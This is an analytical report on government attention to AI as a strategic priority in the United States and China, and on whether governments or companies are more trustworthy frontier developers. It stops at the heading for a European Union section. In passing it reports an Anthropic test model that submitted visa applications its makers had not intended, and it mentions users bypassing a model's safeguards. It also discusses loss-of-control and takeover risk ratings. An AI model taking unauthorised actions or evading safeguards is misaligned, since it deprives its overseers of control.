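# Government attention to AI as a strategic priority, and whether governments or companies are the more trustworthy developers

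## Who builds advanced AI today, and what the two questions ask

Private companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments supply money and contracts, test some of the models, write rules for them and occasionally stop a release. This arrangement raises the questions of whether national governments treat AI as a top strategic priority, and whether a government would be a more trustworthy developer of the most powerful AI than a private company. Treating AI as a top priority means giving it leaders' time, money, staff and binding decisions ahead of rival matters. The two questions are linked because a government that gave AI little attention would be a poor candidate to build it, though the reasons a government might have for giving it a great deal of attention could make it a worse candidate.

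Much of the argument is about systems more advanced than current products. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses a stricter definition that requires AI to match or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, look further ahead to a superintelligence that would substantially surpass humanity in every strategically important activity. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

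### Who does the building

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, collaborations between industry and universities five, universities alone one, and other bodies two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. The list therefore includes models well below the frontier, and it would omit a classified state programme. However, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has reportedly used Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA would have had less reason to use Mythos if it had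 a stronger model of its own, which suggests that US intelligence agencies have no better model in secret.

States take part in most other ways. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes how India pays for computing power for its domestic developers and how the European Union is raising capital for computing centres that it calls AI factories. The EU has also brought AI systems under its product liability rules, so an injured person does not have to prove fault. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to powerful new models before their public release. The administration settled the details in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The US government has gone further at least once, when it directed a temporary restriction on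 access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a publicly available relative of Mythos, after officials came to believe users could bypass the model's safeguards.

### How far a state can go

The forms of state involvement run, roughly, from least to most control:

1. Regulation: the state sets rules that developers must follow and leaves other decisions to them.
2. Procurement: the state buys models or services and attaches conditions to the purchase.
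3. Minority shareholding: the state owns part of a company without controlling it.
4. Legal compulsion: officials order a private company to accept a contract, hand over information or hold back a model.
5. Nationalisation: the state takes over a company's ownership or control.
6. Centralised project: a single project, usually under government control, replaces the competing developers of a country or alliance.
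7. Coalition of governments: several states fund or direct the development of advanced AI together.

A state could also develop AI itself, with its own staff and computers, and leave the companies alone. It would then directly control one developer but gain no new power over the others.

The order is approximate, because a large customer can have more influence over a company than a regulator does. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to classified government systems on condition that they not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected to these conditions. The dispute was about who decides what a model may do, which is most of what ownership would settle, though no one had proposed taking over the company. State control without a takeover, through contracts, legal orders, shareholdings or vetoes, is called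 soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review judges that this is already under way in the United States and expects it to proceed in stages. The government would first learn what developers are doing, then gain a say over particular releases, then use the models in its own classified operations. It would seize companies outright only after those measures had failed or in a crisis, though one draft Senate bill already mentions "potential nationalization".

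It is unclear how much an American president could compel AI companies to do under existing law. The main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. On Hastings-Woodhouse's broad reading, the act lets the executive make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of the supplies needed for that work. If a government project took all the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would come close to nationalisation with no change of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the feasibility of this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the narrower view that the act mainly gives government orders priority. On that reading, a president who wanted willing engineers would have to offer the companies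 a profitable partnership.

The same paper expects that in a partnership between the United States and its allies, Washington would notify and consult the others and then decide. Such a coalition would in effect be one state's project with several contributors. A European scheme modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly, might share decisions more evenly.

### Six signs of priority

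A government can call AI its highest priority in an afternoon. Six signs help to establish whether it acts accordingly.

| Sign | What counts as evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in official strategy | AI's place among stated national goals, and what stands above it | A strategy can list a dozen "top" priorities |
| Leaders' time | Decisions and meetings that the head of government handles in person | One crisis can fill a week and leave nothing behind |
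| Money | Public funds spent, compared with rival programmes | Officials can relabel old spending or claim private investment as their own |
| Staff | Skilled people in post, with authority to act | An office can exist on paper |
| Binding rules | Laws and orders with penalties, and a record of enforcement | A rule without enforcement changes little |
| Willingness to give something up | Growth, trade, secrecy or military advantage that a government forgoes for the sake of its AI policy | A government may not have foreseen the cost |

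The last sign is the hardest to fake. The restriction on Fable 5 had a downside of this sort, since interventions like it make publicly downloadable Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers. The officials involved may or may not have weighed that downside.

A speech is weaker evidence of a government's priorities than a budget or a law because almost any government can easily give one. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a costly signal as a pledge that is credible because those who make it would suffer political, reputational or financial losses if they backed down. CSET was writing about rival states trying to judge each other's intentions, but the same reasoning applies to an outsider trying to judge a government's priorities.

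Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of governments that truly put AI first give speeches saying so, and that 80 per cent of other governments do too. An observer who thinks a government is 50 per cent likely to put AI first should raise that estimate only to about 53 per cent after hearing such a speech. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the first group pass a demanding AI law, but only 3 per cent of the second do. Seeing the law should raise the observer's estimate from 50 to about 91 per cent. The absence of a law is much weaker evidence, lowering the estimate from 50 to about 42 per cent, because in this example most governments that put AI first have not passed one either.

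American politics has a case close to each end of this scale. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, notes that the document creates no legal duty, imposes no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that the two sides had since agreed on deadlines, including the end of 2026 for an outside auditor. Deadlines make failure easier to see, which puts the companies' reputations at slightly more risk, but the government has staked very little.

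A federal statute needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, and then the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, supporters need 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override the veto, as Wiblin sets out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Legislators who assemble these majorities use up time and favours they could have used for something else. Similarly, money spent on computing centres cannot also pay for warships. An executive order commits a government more than a speech does, but less than a statute. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but his successor revoked it in January 2025.

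### Attention to the asset and attention to the risk

Even high marks on all six signs would not show whether a government sees AI as an economic and military asset to acquire faster than its rivals, is concerned about the risks of AGI, or both. Those risks include humans losing control over the systems and a small group using them to take power permanently. Interest in AI as an asset tends to lead to subsidies, chip factories and military contracts, while concern about the risks should lead to mandatory tests, limits on development and talks with rivals about shared restraint.

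Even a government that talks about AGI specifically may see it only as an asset. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The recommendation shows serious attention to AGI but is little evidence of concern about its dangers.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, compare four possible futures, one of which combines high government attention with several high risks. In it, the US government races to build advanced AI in a national project, which would score at or near the top on every sign in the table. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to the models, but its risks of lost control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Continued private development under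 light regulation gets the same rating for loss of control, a worse one for misuse and medium ratings for war and authoritarian rule. Only an internationally agreed halt gets a low rating for loss of control. These ratings are the judgements of researchers who regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks control is an easier problem would rate the national project less harshly, but its risks of war and authoritarian rule do not depend on how hard control is.

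Some evidence belongs under both headings. When US officials examine a model before release, they may find a dangerous capability in time to limit it, and they also get an early look at a tool the intelligence services may want. The Cairo Review describes the government as both evaluator and early user under the June order. Counting this access only as a safety measure would overstate how much attention risk receives.

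### What makes a developer trustworthy

Trust is people's attitude toward a developer, while trustworthiness is how far they can rely on it to act safely and in the public interest. One can rise while the other falls. Kalash warns, for example, that a small public shareholding might win a company goodwill while making the state less willing to investigate it. Opinion polls measure trust, but comparing governments with companies as developers requires evidence about trustworthiness, which has four parts.

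Competence is the ability of a developer that wants to build and guard a dangerous system safely to do so. Neither companies nor governments have all of it. Companies employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models. But a study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, found that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

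Motive is what the developer wants and what it stands to gain by acting badly. CSET notes that the incentives of AI companies may diverge from those of their home states. This divergence can count against a company, as when profit pushes it to release a model early, or in its favor. Anthropic diverged from the state when it refused to support mass domestic surveillance, and many citizens would prefer the company's motive there.

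Openness is how much outsiders can find out. Neither companies nor governments currently do well on it. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the US government had completed its framework for testing frontier models weeks earlier but still had not published it.

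Answerability is the part that depends least on the developer's character. A developer is answerable, or accountable, when others can obtain an explanation, impose a penalty or remove those in charge. For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, and that staff who dissent have protected channels. Current practice falls short of this. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the US executive can keep a model off the market without published criteria, stated reasons or any route of appeal. Cato is a libertarian think tank that is generally suspicious of regulators, but its complaint is about missing procedures, which a government could add if it wished.

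Strength in one part of trustworthiness does not make up for weakness in another. Skill makes a developer with bad motives more dangerous, and without accountability, a developer's good motives last only as long as the people who hold them stay in charge. The parts can also conflict. For example, publishing how a laboratory protects its models helps both auditors and thieves.

### Which government

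Any rating of "government" on these four parts has to specify which government and which part of it. In a working democracy, voters can remove the leaders who control a project and courts can overrule them, while the leaders of an autocracy answer mainly to one another. Agencies within a single state also have different jobs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian agency, evaluates companies' models, while a military department wants to use them in operations. If the Pentagon had built Claude itself, no supplier could have insisted on the two conditions that the Pentagon disliked.

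The labels are a poor guide on their own, however. China has more ways than the United States to direct its companies, through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Even so, The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. The lack of public evidence proves less in China than it would in the United States, but the contrast still undermines the assumption that private developers in a democracy stay further from the armed forces.

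A democratic government's project can also escape democratic checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the Manhattan Project drew money from an account that its organisers concealed from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Voters in the 1944 presidential election could not consider the bomb because they did not know the government was building it.

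## How high AI ranks in the United States government

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and no other government has power over them comparable to that of the United States. In 2026 AI ranked very high on Washington's official lists of priorities and took up a good deal of President Trump's own time. Federal spending on AI grew quickly from a small base. The new bodies that oversee AI were staffed largely by people who already had other jobs, and most new safety commitments were voluntary.

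### Rank in official strategy

The White House website's menu lists "Lead the World in AI" first among nine "Top Priorities", ahead of the economy, national security and the border. The menu appears, for example, above the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the president's September order to rename AI. This ranking is weak evidence of the government's priorities, since it doesn't require any official to act differently.

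Better evidence comes from the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, because federal agencies should plan their security research around it. It applies the 2025 National Security Strategy, the president's general statement of security goals, to science and technology. The 2025 strategy has three priority areas for battlefield dominance: undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. The stated aim is "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but a "competitive advantage" in AI. The weaker phrase may only mean that officials expect rivals to stay close in AI whatever Washington does, but it is hard to reconcile with AI being the government's single top priority.

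AI does stand out in the August document as the only field that appears on four separate lists. They cover the three battlefield priorities, 12 technologies that support those priorities, 14 "critical and emerging" technologies that matter to national security, and three fields that could transform the security landscape in ways nobody can yet predict. Space is missing from the last list, and biotechnology and quantum computing are missing from the first two. AI's place near the top of the two longer lists doesn't indicate its rank, because those lists are alphabetical.

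All of this evidence ranks AI only against other technologies. A science strategy cannot show whether AI comes before immigration, trade or the defence of Taiwan. The passages quoted from the 2025 strategy suggest that AI matters there mainly as a means to other ends. In one, the administration wants American technology and standards to lead the world, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing". Another describes economic and technological pre-eminence as the surest way to prevent a major war. On this view AI ranks high, as one of the main supports of American power, but that does not make it the government's first concern.

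### The president's time, and a change of vocabulary

Trump has handled AI policy personally. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on previewing new models a few hours beforehand (Breaking Defense, 2026), and he signed a looser version in June. On 29 September he had lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks of AI, signed the White House accord with six companies and ordered the government to rename the technology. Five days later he announced a task force whose members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury. His involvement lasted months, so it was more than a response to a single crisis.

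The government spent some of that time renaming AI. The September order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Marine Corps relayed the instruction to its personnel in October. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from 2021, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office got a new logo and web address, but its programmes, tenders and partnerships continued as before.

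The change makes federal documents easy to misread. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever the legal definition of AI already covered, including ordinary software, rather than the hypothetical superintelligence that researchers discuss. The president has asked his science adviser to propose a new definition, so this may change. A "Super Intelligence Force" is therefore an AI task force, and its name is not evidence that its officials are thinking about machines more capable than humans. According to Hindustan Times, the new name is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. If so, the order shows that the president cares about AI's reputation, but it is little evidence of how he weighs AI against other priorities.

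### Staff and offices

The most substantial instruction of the year to federal staff was a national security memorandum that Trump signed in June, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. As the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes it, they must:

- bring in the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers;
- build high-security computing facilities that can run future systems at scale;
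- set up a reserve of leading experts from outside government;
- review their main guidance on AI every year, with a new directive on autonomy in weapons from the Pentagon;
- ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without prior approval.

The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that, according to the White House, had slowed adoption and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It followed agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. The instructions are better evidence than a speech because they bind the agencies and are specific enough to check later. But the White House attached no sum of money to them when it announced them, and computing facilities of that kind are expensive. Almost every instruction is about using AI. The main exception requires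 systems in the field to be robust, steerable and controllable, which a commander would want from any weapon.

The Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has a wider remit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defence Secretary Hegseth are members, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part as outsiders. The people involved are so senior that they are unlikely to have much time for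 it, and each of the four leaders already has a full-time post.

Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. According to press accounts, the charter calls for a broad study of risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, along with biological threats, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under the charter, the Force would also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

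At the meeting, the members set up three committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting and the government's response, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director run a separate group that follows up the White House accord. The members also commissioned a risk study from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks will lead, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

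The Force's leaders have warned companies that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but it is less clear what they could do about an offender. The published accounts mention no budget for the Force and no power to make rules or impose fines, and the White House's summary of the meeting describes it as established for 120 days. Clayton told CNBC that any punishment would come through the FTC or the Justice Department. Those agencies can enforce only existing laws, and a company that keeps quiet about an incident may not have broken any federal law. That is presumably why the charter raises the question of a legal duty.

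The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends which offences to pursue first and deals with the president's Force. Two of Blanche's subordinates chair it, and the FBI and seven other parts of the department each send a representative. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, although they can skip this step in an emergency.

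ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the Justice Department's new task force replaced an AI task force that the previous attorney general had announced in January, and took over its staff and open cases. The announcement should therefore not be counted as creating a second office, though better coordination may still produce more prosecutions. The task force mostly targets those who misuse or steal AI, such as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but one of its chairs also wants to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. On legislation, its remit is to support proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the memorandum quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

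### Money

The best public count of federal AI contracts is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution. It covers contracts in a commercial database that have "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions, and gives two totals for each batch. Obligated money is what the government has committed to pay, and potential value is the most it could pay if it used every option and placed every order the contracts allow.

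| Batch | Period covered | Contracts | Obligated | Potential | Obligated as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Denford and colleagues report that obligated money rose by 966 per cent between the last two batches, but the batches cover periods of different lengths. Per year, obligations rose about sevenfold, from roughly $0.4 billion in the 2024 batch to $2.9 billion in the 2026 batch. Few federal programmes are likely to have grown as fast.

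The latest AI contracts allow the government to spend up to $91.8 billion. It had committed about eight cents of each of those dollars. Some gap is normal, because a contract signed in March 2026 has had no time to accumulate orders. But most of the $91.8 billion is in contracts that set a price separately for each order, so the government can stop ordering. Quoting the full amount as federal AI spending overstates the actual commitment about thirteenfold.

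The Pentagon accounts for nearly all of that limit, with $90.7 billion of the potential value and 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, which suggests that AI is mainly a military priority. The Department of Health and Human Services comes second, with 134 contracts worth up to $138 million. NASA is third, with 71 contracts worth up to $45 million, slightly less than in the previous batch. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had an AI contract.

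The count is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes the full value of any contract that mentions AI, even in passing, but misses AI-guided weapons whose descriptions don't use the term. It also excludes salaries, research grants and, presumably, secret contracts. Some of the figures are inconsistent too. Denford and colleagues attribute 657 contracts to the Defence Department in 2024, although the batch for that year contains only 489, perhaps because they carried earlier contracts forward. The orders of magnitude are probably right, but the exact growth rates are unreliable.

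The count may leave out most of at least one large programme, the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The administration claims to have announced more than $5 billion for it, according to 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language report of a White House statement. The order that began it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the energy secretary 270 days to try to show a first working version of its computing platform, "subject to available appropriations". The phrase is routine, but it reflects the fact that a president who announces a programme still needs Congress to fund it.

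It helps to set these sums beside what companies spend. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, that the four companies planned capital spending of about that amount for the year. The comparison takes three steps:

1. Federal obligations of $7.2 billion over about two and a half years come to roughly $2.9 billion a year.
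2. $725 billion divided by $2.9 billion is 250, so the companies planned to spend about $250 for every dollar that the government committed. At about $2 billion a day, they would match a year of federal obligations in a day and a half.
3. If the government added all $5 billion of the Genesis money in a single year, the ratio would fall to about 92 to 1. If it somehow spent the entire $91.8 billion limit in one year, the ratio would be about 8 to 1.

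Even on the most generous assumption, the federal government is a modest customer of an AI industry that finances itself. A government project could not match the frontier companies at anything near present funding. It would need far more money from Congress, or else the use of the companies' own computers. The administration does not seem to want such a project at the moment. The White House instructs agencies to spend research money where it complements private investment rather than competes with it, and acknowledges that companies have critical capabilities that the government lacks.

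The ratio is much weaker evidence of how highly the government ranks AI. The companies' capital spending covers buildings and machines worldwide, including warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, whereas federal contracts mostly buy services that run on machines someone else has paid for. The company figure is also a plan for one year, while the federal figure is an average of past commitments. More fundamentally, a government that badly wanted its country to lead in AI, and saw investors already paying for it, would have little reason to spend its own money on the same thing. A better test of priority would compare federal spending on AI with spending on submarines and space, the other two battlefield priorities, which have no private investors on this scale to share the cost. The Brookings count covers only AI, so it does not allow that comparison.

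### Binding rules, and what Washington gives up

Most of what the administration has asked of AI companies is voluntary, including the preview of new models under the June order and the promises in the White House accord. The firmest rules are aimed abroad. In 2025 Congress wrote into law a programme that restricts American investment in adversaries' advanced technology. The White House plans to keep adjusting the programme's limits on AI, semiconductors and supercomputers, and to extend it to other areas touched by China's efforts to turn civilian technology to military use. American investors lose the returns they might have earned, but the programme shows how much the government cares about keeping AI from China.

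The government has also used coercive power against an American developer. When Anthropic would not drop its two conditions on how the Pentagon could use its models, the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Denford and colleagues judge that this effectively ended its work for the federal government well beyond the Pentagon. The government gave up one of its best suppliers for the freedom to use AI as it liked, so the case shows that it was willing to make sacrifices for control over the technology rather than for safety. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, since the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos in June, according to The Cairo Review.

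The administration has also taken a political risk. In a Quinnipiac poll that Hindustan Times cites, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump kept rejecting calls for more regulation even as AI became a volatile issue in the midterm elections. Democrats then won majorities in Congress, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) noted. Nobody can say how many votes, if any, the Republicans lost over AI. But a president who keeps an unpopular position through an election campaign probably means it, and this may be the best single piece of evidence that Trump puts American leadership in AI ahead of competing aims.

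He has been less willing to give up speed. The order he refused to sign in May would have set a voluntary preview period of 90 days, and the one he signed in June set 30. He explained that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. The longer period would have added only two months to a review that companies were free to decline. If the administration considered even that too long a delay, it cannot have put a high value on what the extra testing might find.

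### A priority, a slogan or a race

People who believe that AI is now a top priority in Washington can point to the rank of the officials involved and the number of departments that have received orders. The lack of rules is weak evidence against this view, because this administration thinks regulation slows AI down and would write few rules however important it considered AI. Judging by strict laws will underrate any government that wants the technology to grow quickly, as will judging by public budgets when private investors are paying. The view seems right, or nearly right, about AI as an economic and military asset.

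The rival view is that the government's declarations about AI go further than its actions. Democrats in Congress have made a similar complaint about the Force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authority behind it, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations. Opposition politicians would probably object in any case, but several influential Republican senators had also not heard of the plan before Trump announced it, according to Politico reporting relayed in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. If the White House meant to turn the Force's work into law soon, it would probably have told them.

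This criticism is most convincing where it concerns risk. The gap between the government's words and its commitments matters little for building AI faster, because companies want that too and their money can replace public money. But only a government can create a legal duty to report accidents or a regulator with the power to punish, so the gap matters a great deal for managing risk.

The August strategy supports the remaining claim fairly well, that the attention goes to beating China and hardly any of it to the dangers of AGI. It mentions AGI once, as something that "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The White House wants the United States to reach AGI first so that a breakthrough does not take it by surprise, and it rules out halting progress. The strategy's list of threats to the homeland covers borders, nuclear deterrence, missiles, cyberattacks and biological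 weapons, but not losing control of an AI system. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House accepts that rivals can sometimes benefit from mutual restraint, but its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space.

Some evidence, most of it recent, points the other way. The same strategy lists "interpretability and control" (research on understanding AI systems and keeping them to their instructions) among 12 AI topics that agencies should support. In October the Force went further and made "model control and accountability" one of three subjects for its risk study, alongside cybersecurity and biological threats. According to Stan, its first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Senior officials were at least dealing with an AI system that had done something its makers had not intended, though this is far less serious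 than a machine permanently escaping human control.

The White House has paid some attention to loss of control by asking for a study of it, though a study is about the least a government can do about a possible problem. The February report should make the administration's position clearer. If the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents and the president asks Congress to enact it, he will have accepted the kind of constraint on American companies that he has so far refused.

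## How high AI ranks in China, Europe and other countries

China treats AI as a leading technology priority, mainly because it wants to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces. The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules for frontier developers, the United Kingdom has hired public employees to test their models, and India and the Gulf states have focused on funding and computing power. There is less evidence about all of these governments than about the United States, especially on budgets and how leaders spend their time, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that a government is indifferent to AI.

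### China's five-year plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the draft made "AI Plus" a top national priority. AI Plus, first announced in 2024, is a programme for using AI in industry, public services and government.

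The plan's targets suggest that AI is a lower priority. None of its 20 headline indicators, which appear in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, measures AI. Eight of the 20 are binding, and those cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy supply. The indicator closest to AI is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent, but it is "anticipatory", meaning an expected result rather than an obligation. A provincial governor could therefore do badly on AI and still meet every binding target. Part of the reason may be that AI, unlike grain, has no agreed measure.

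AI ranks higher when compared with other technologies. It comes first in a list of eight fields of frontier science, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and this list, unlike the longer American ones, is not alphabetical. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects AI with the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures". In EUCLERA's translation, however, that promise is about priorities such as integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not among the examples, although chips and software are what Chinese AI developers most need. The government also has military reasons for its interest in AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reads the plan as prioritising the army's shift toward "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

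### Chinese money, computers and rules

No public figure covers everything the Chinese state spends on AI, and the plan's chapters on AI and computing contain no budget. The largest relevant sum is a $47.5 billion fund for semiconductor production, recorded in the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. Only part of the fund counts as AI spending, since most chips go into phones, cars and other machines, but that part matters because a shortage of advanced chips is the main obstacle American policy has created for China.

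By 2025 China had 85 AI supercomputers that the state owned or shared with private partners, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Europe and Central Asia together had 44, and North America had 41. These figures don't measure size, so a small cluster counts as much as an enormous one. Private companies also own most of the world's large-scale AI computing, so China's lead in state-backed machines does not mean it leads in computing power.

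In the plan, the government promises a nationwide network for sharing computing power and encourages public bodies to buy or lease it. It promises only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters.

There is less evidence for the other signs. Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan for the global governance of AI in July 2025, and President Xi discussed the subject with Trump in September 2026, but neither event shows how much of a normal week the two leaders spend on AI. The government wants universities to expand courses in AI and integrated circuits, which should produce more engineers but does not show how many officials work on AI policy.

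China has passed only one AI-related law by Stanford HAI's count, but this understates how far it regulates AI, because Chinese regulators can bind companies without a new statute. In March 2025, for example, they finalised rules requiring labels on AI-generated content.

Bego (2026) notes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that governments seeking independence in technology may accept higher prices or less mature products. China's plan calls for hardware and software that the country controls. If that means Chinese laboratories train models on worse chips than they could have bought abroad, Beijing is giving up some AI capability now for security later. It is unclear how much it is giving up, and American restrictions would have forced part of this loss anyway.

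### Does China want AGI, or AI in every factory?

The plan is open to two readings. On the first, China's leaders want AI in as many workplaces as possible and care less about owning the most capable system. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and many of its details are mundane, such as forecasting the output of new energy sources, helping teachers, supporting diagnosis in local clinics and supervising markets. The Star reports a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. How ambitious that is depends on what counts as integration, since a factory run entirely by AI and an office where someone drafts letters with a chatbot might both qualify. The government's annual work report in March had the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026)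 summarised it as encouraging large-scale commercial use.

General AI, by contrast, gets half a sentence in the plan's section on algorithms. The government says it will encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

On the second reading, the leaders also mean to build AGI and see no advantage in advertising it. The plan's list for brain science contains a more definite promise, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan's brief mention of AGI proves little, because the American science strategy of August 2026 also mentions AGI only once, and the White House openly wants to build it first. The chip restrictions make China's intentions harder to judge, because a government whose companies cannot buy enough advanced chips has good reason to stress applications, whatever it hopes to build once it has them. The campaign for domestic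 chips would help with either applications or AGI.

The first reading fits the public record better. The detailed commitments are mostly about use, and a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have gone beyond feasibility studies for its largest clusters, although a published plan would not reveal a secret programme. The plan contains both aims, though, so the most natural interpretation is that China wants to spread existing AI through the economy while keeping a smaller bet on AGI. Bego separates the AI race into a race to the frontier, a race to spread AI through the economy and a race to find uses for it, and judges China better placed in the last two, which are also the ones the plan emphasises.

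The plan also addresses risk. Its general principles pair development with security, and its AI research agenda includes interpretability and data security. The government also wants a comprehensive system for evaluating what models can do, and it wants officials to adopt large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly" way. It is hard to tell how much of this concerns dangers from AGI, because "security" and "order" in Chinese policy also cover social stability and the Communist Party's control of information. A chatbot safety test may therefore partly check whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable.

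### The European Union

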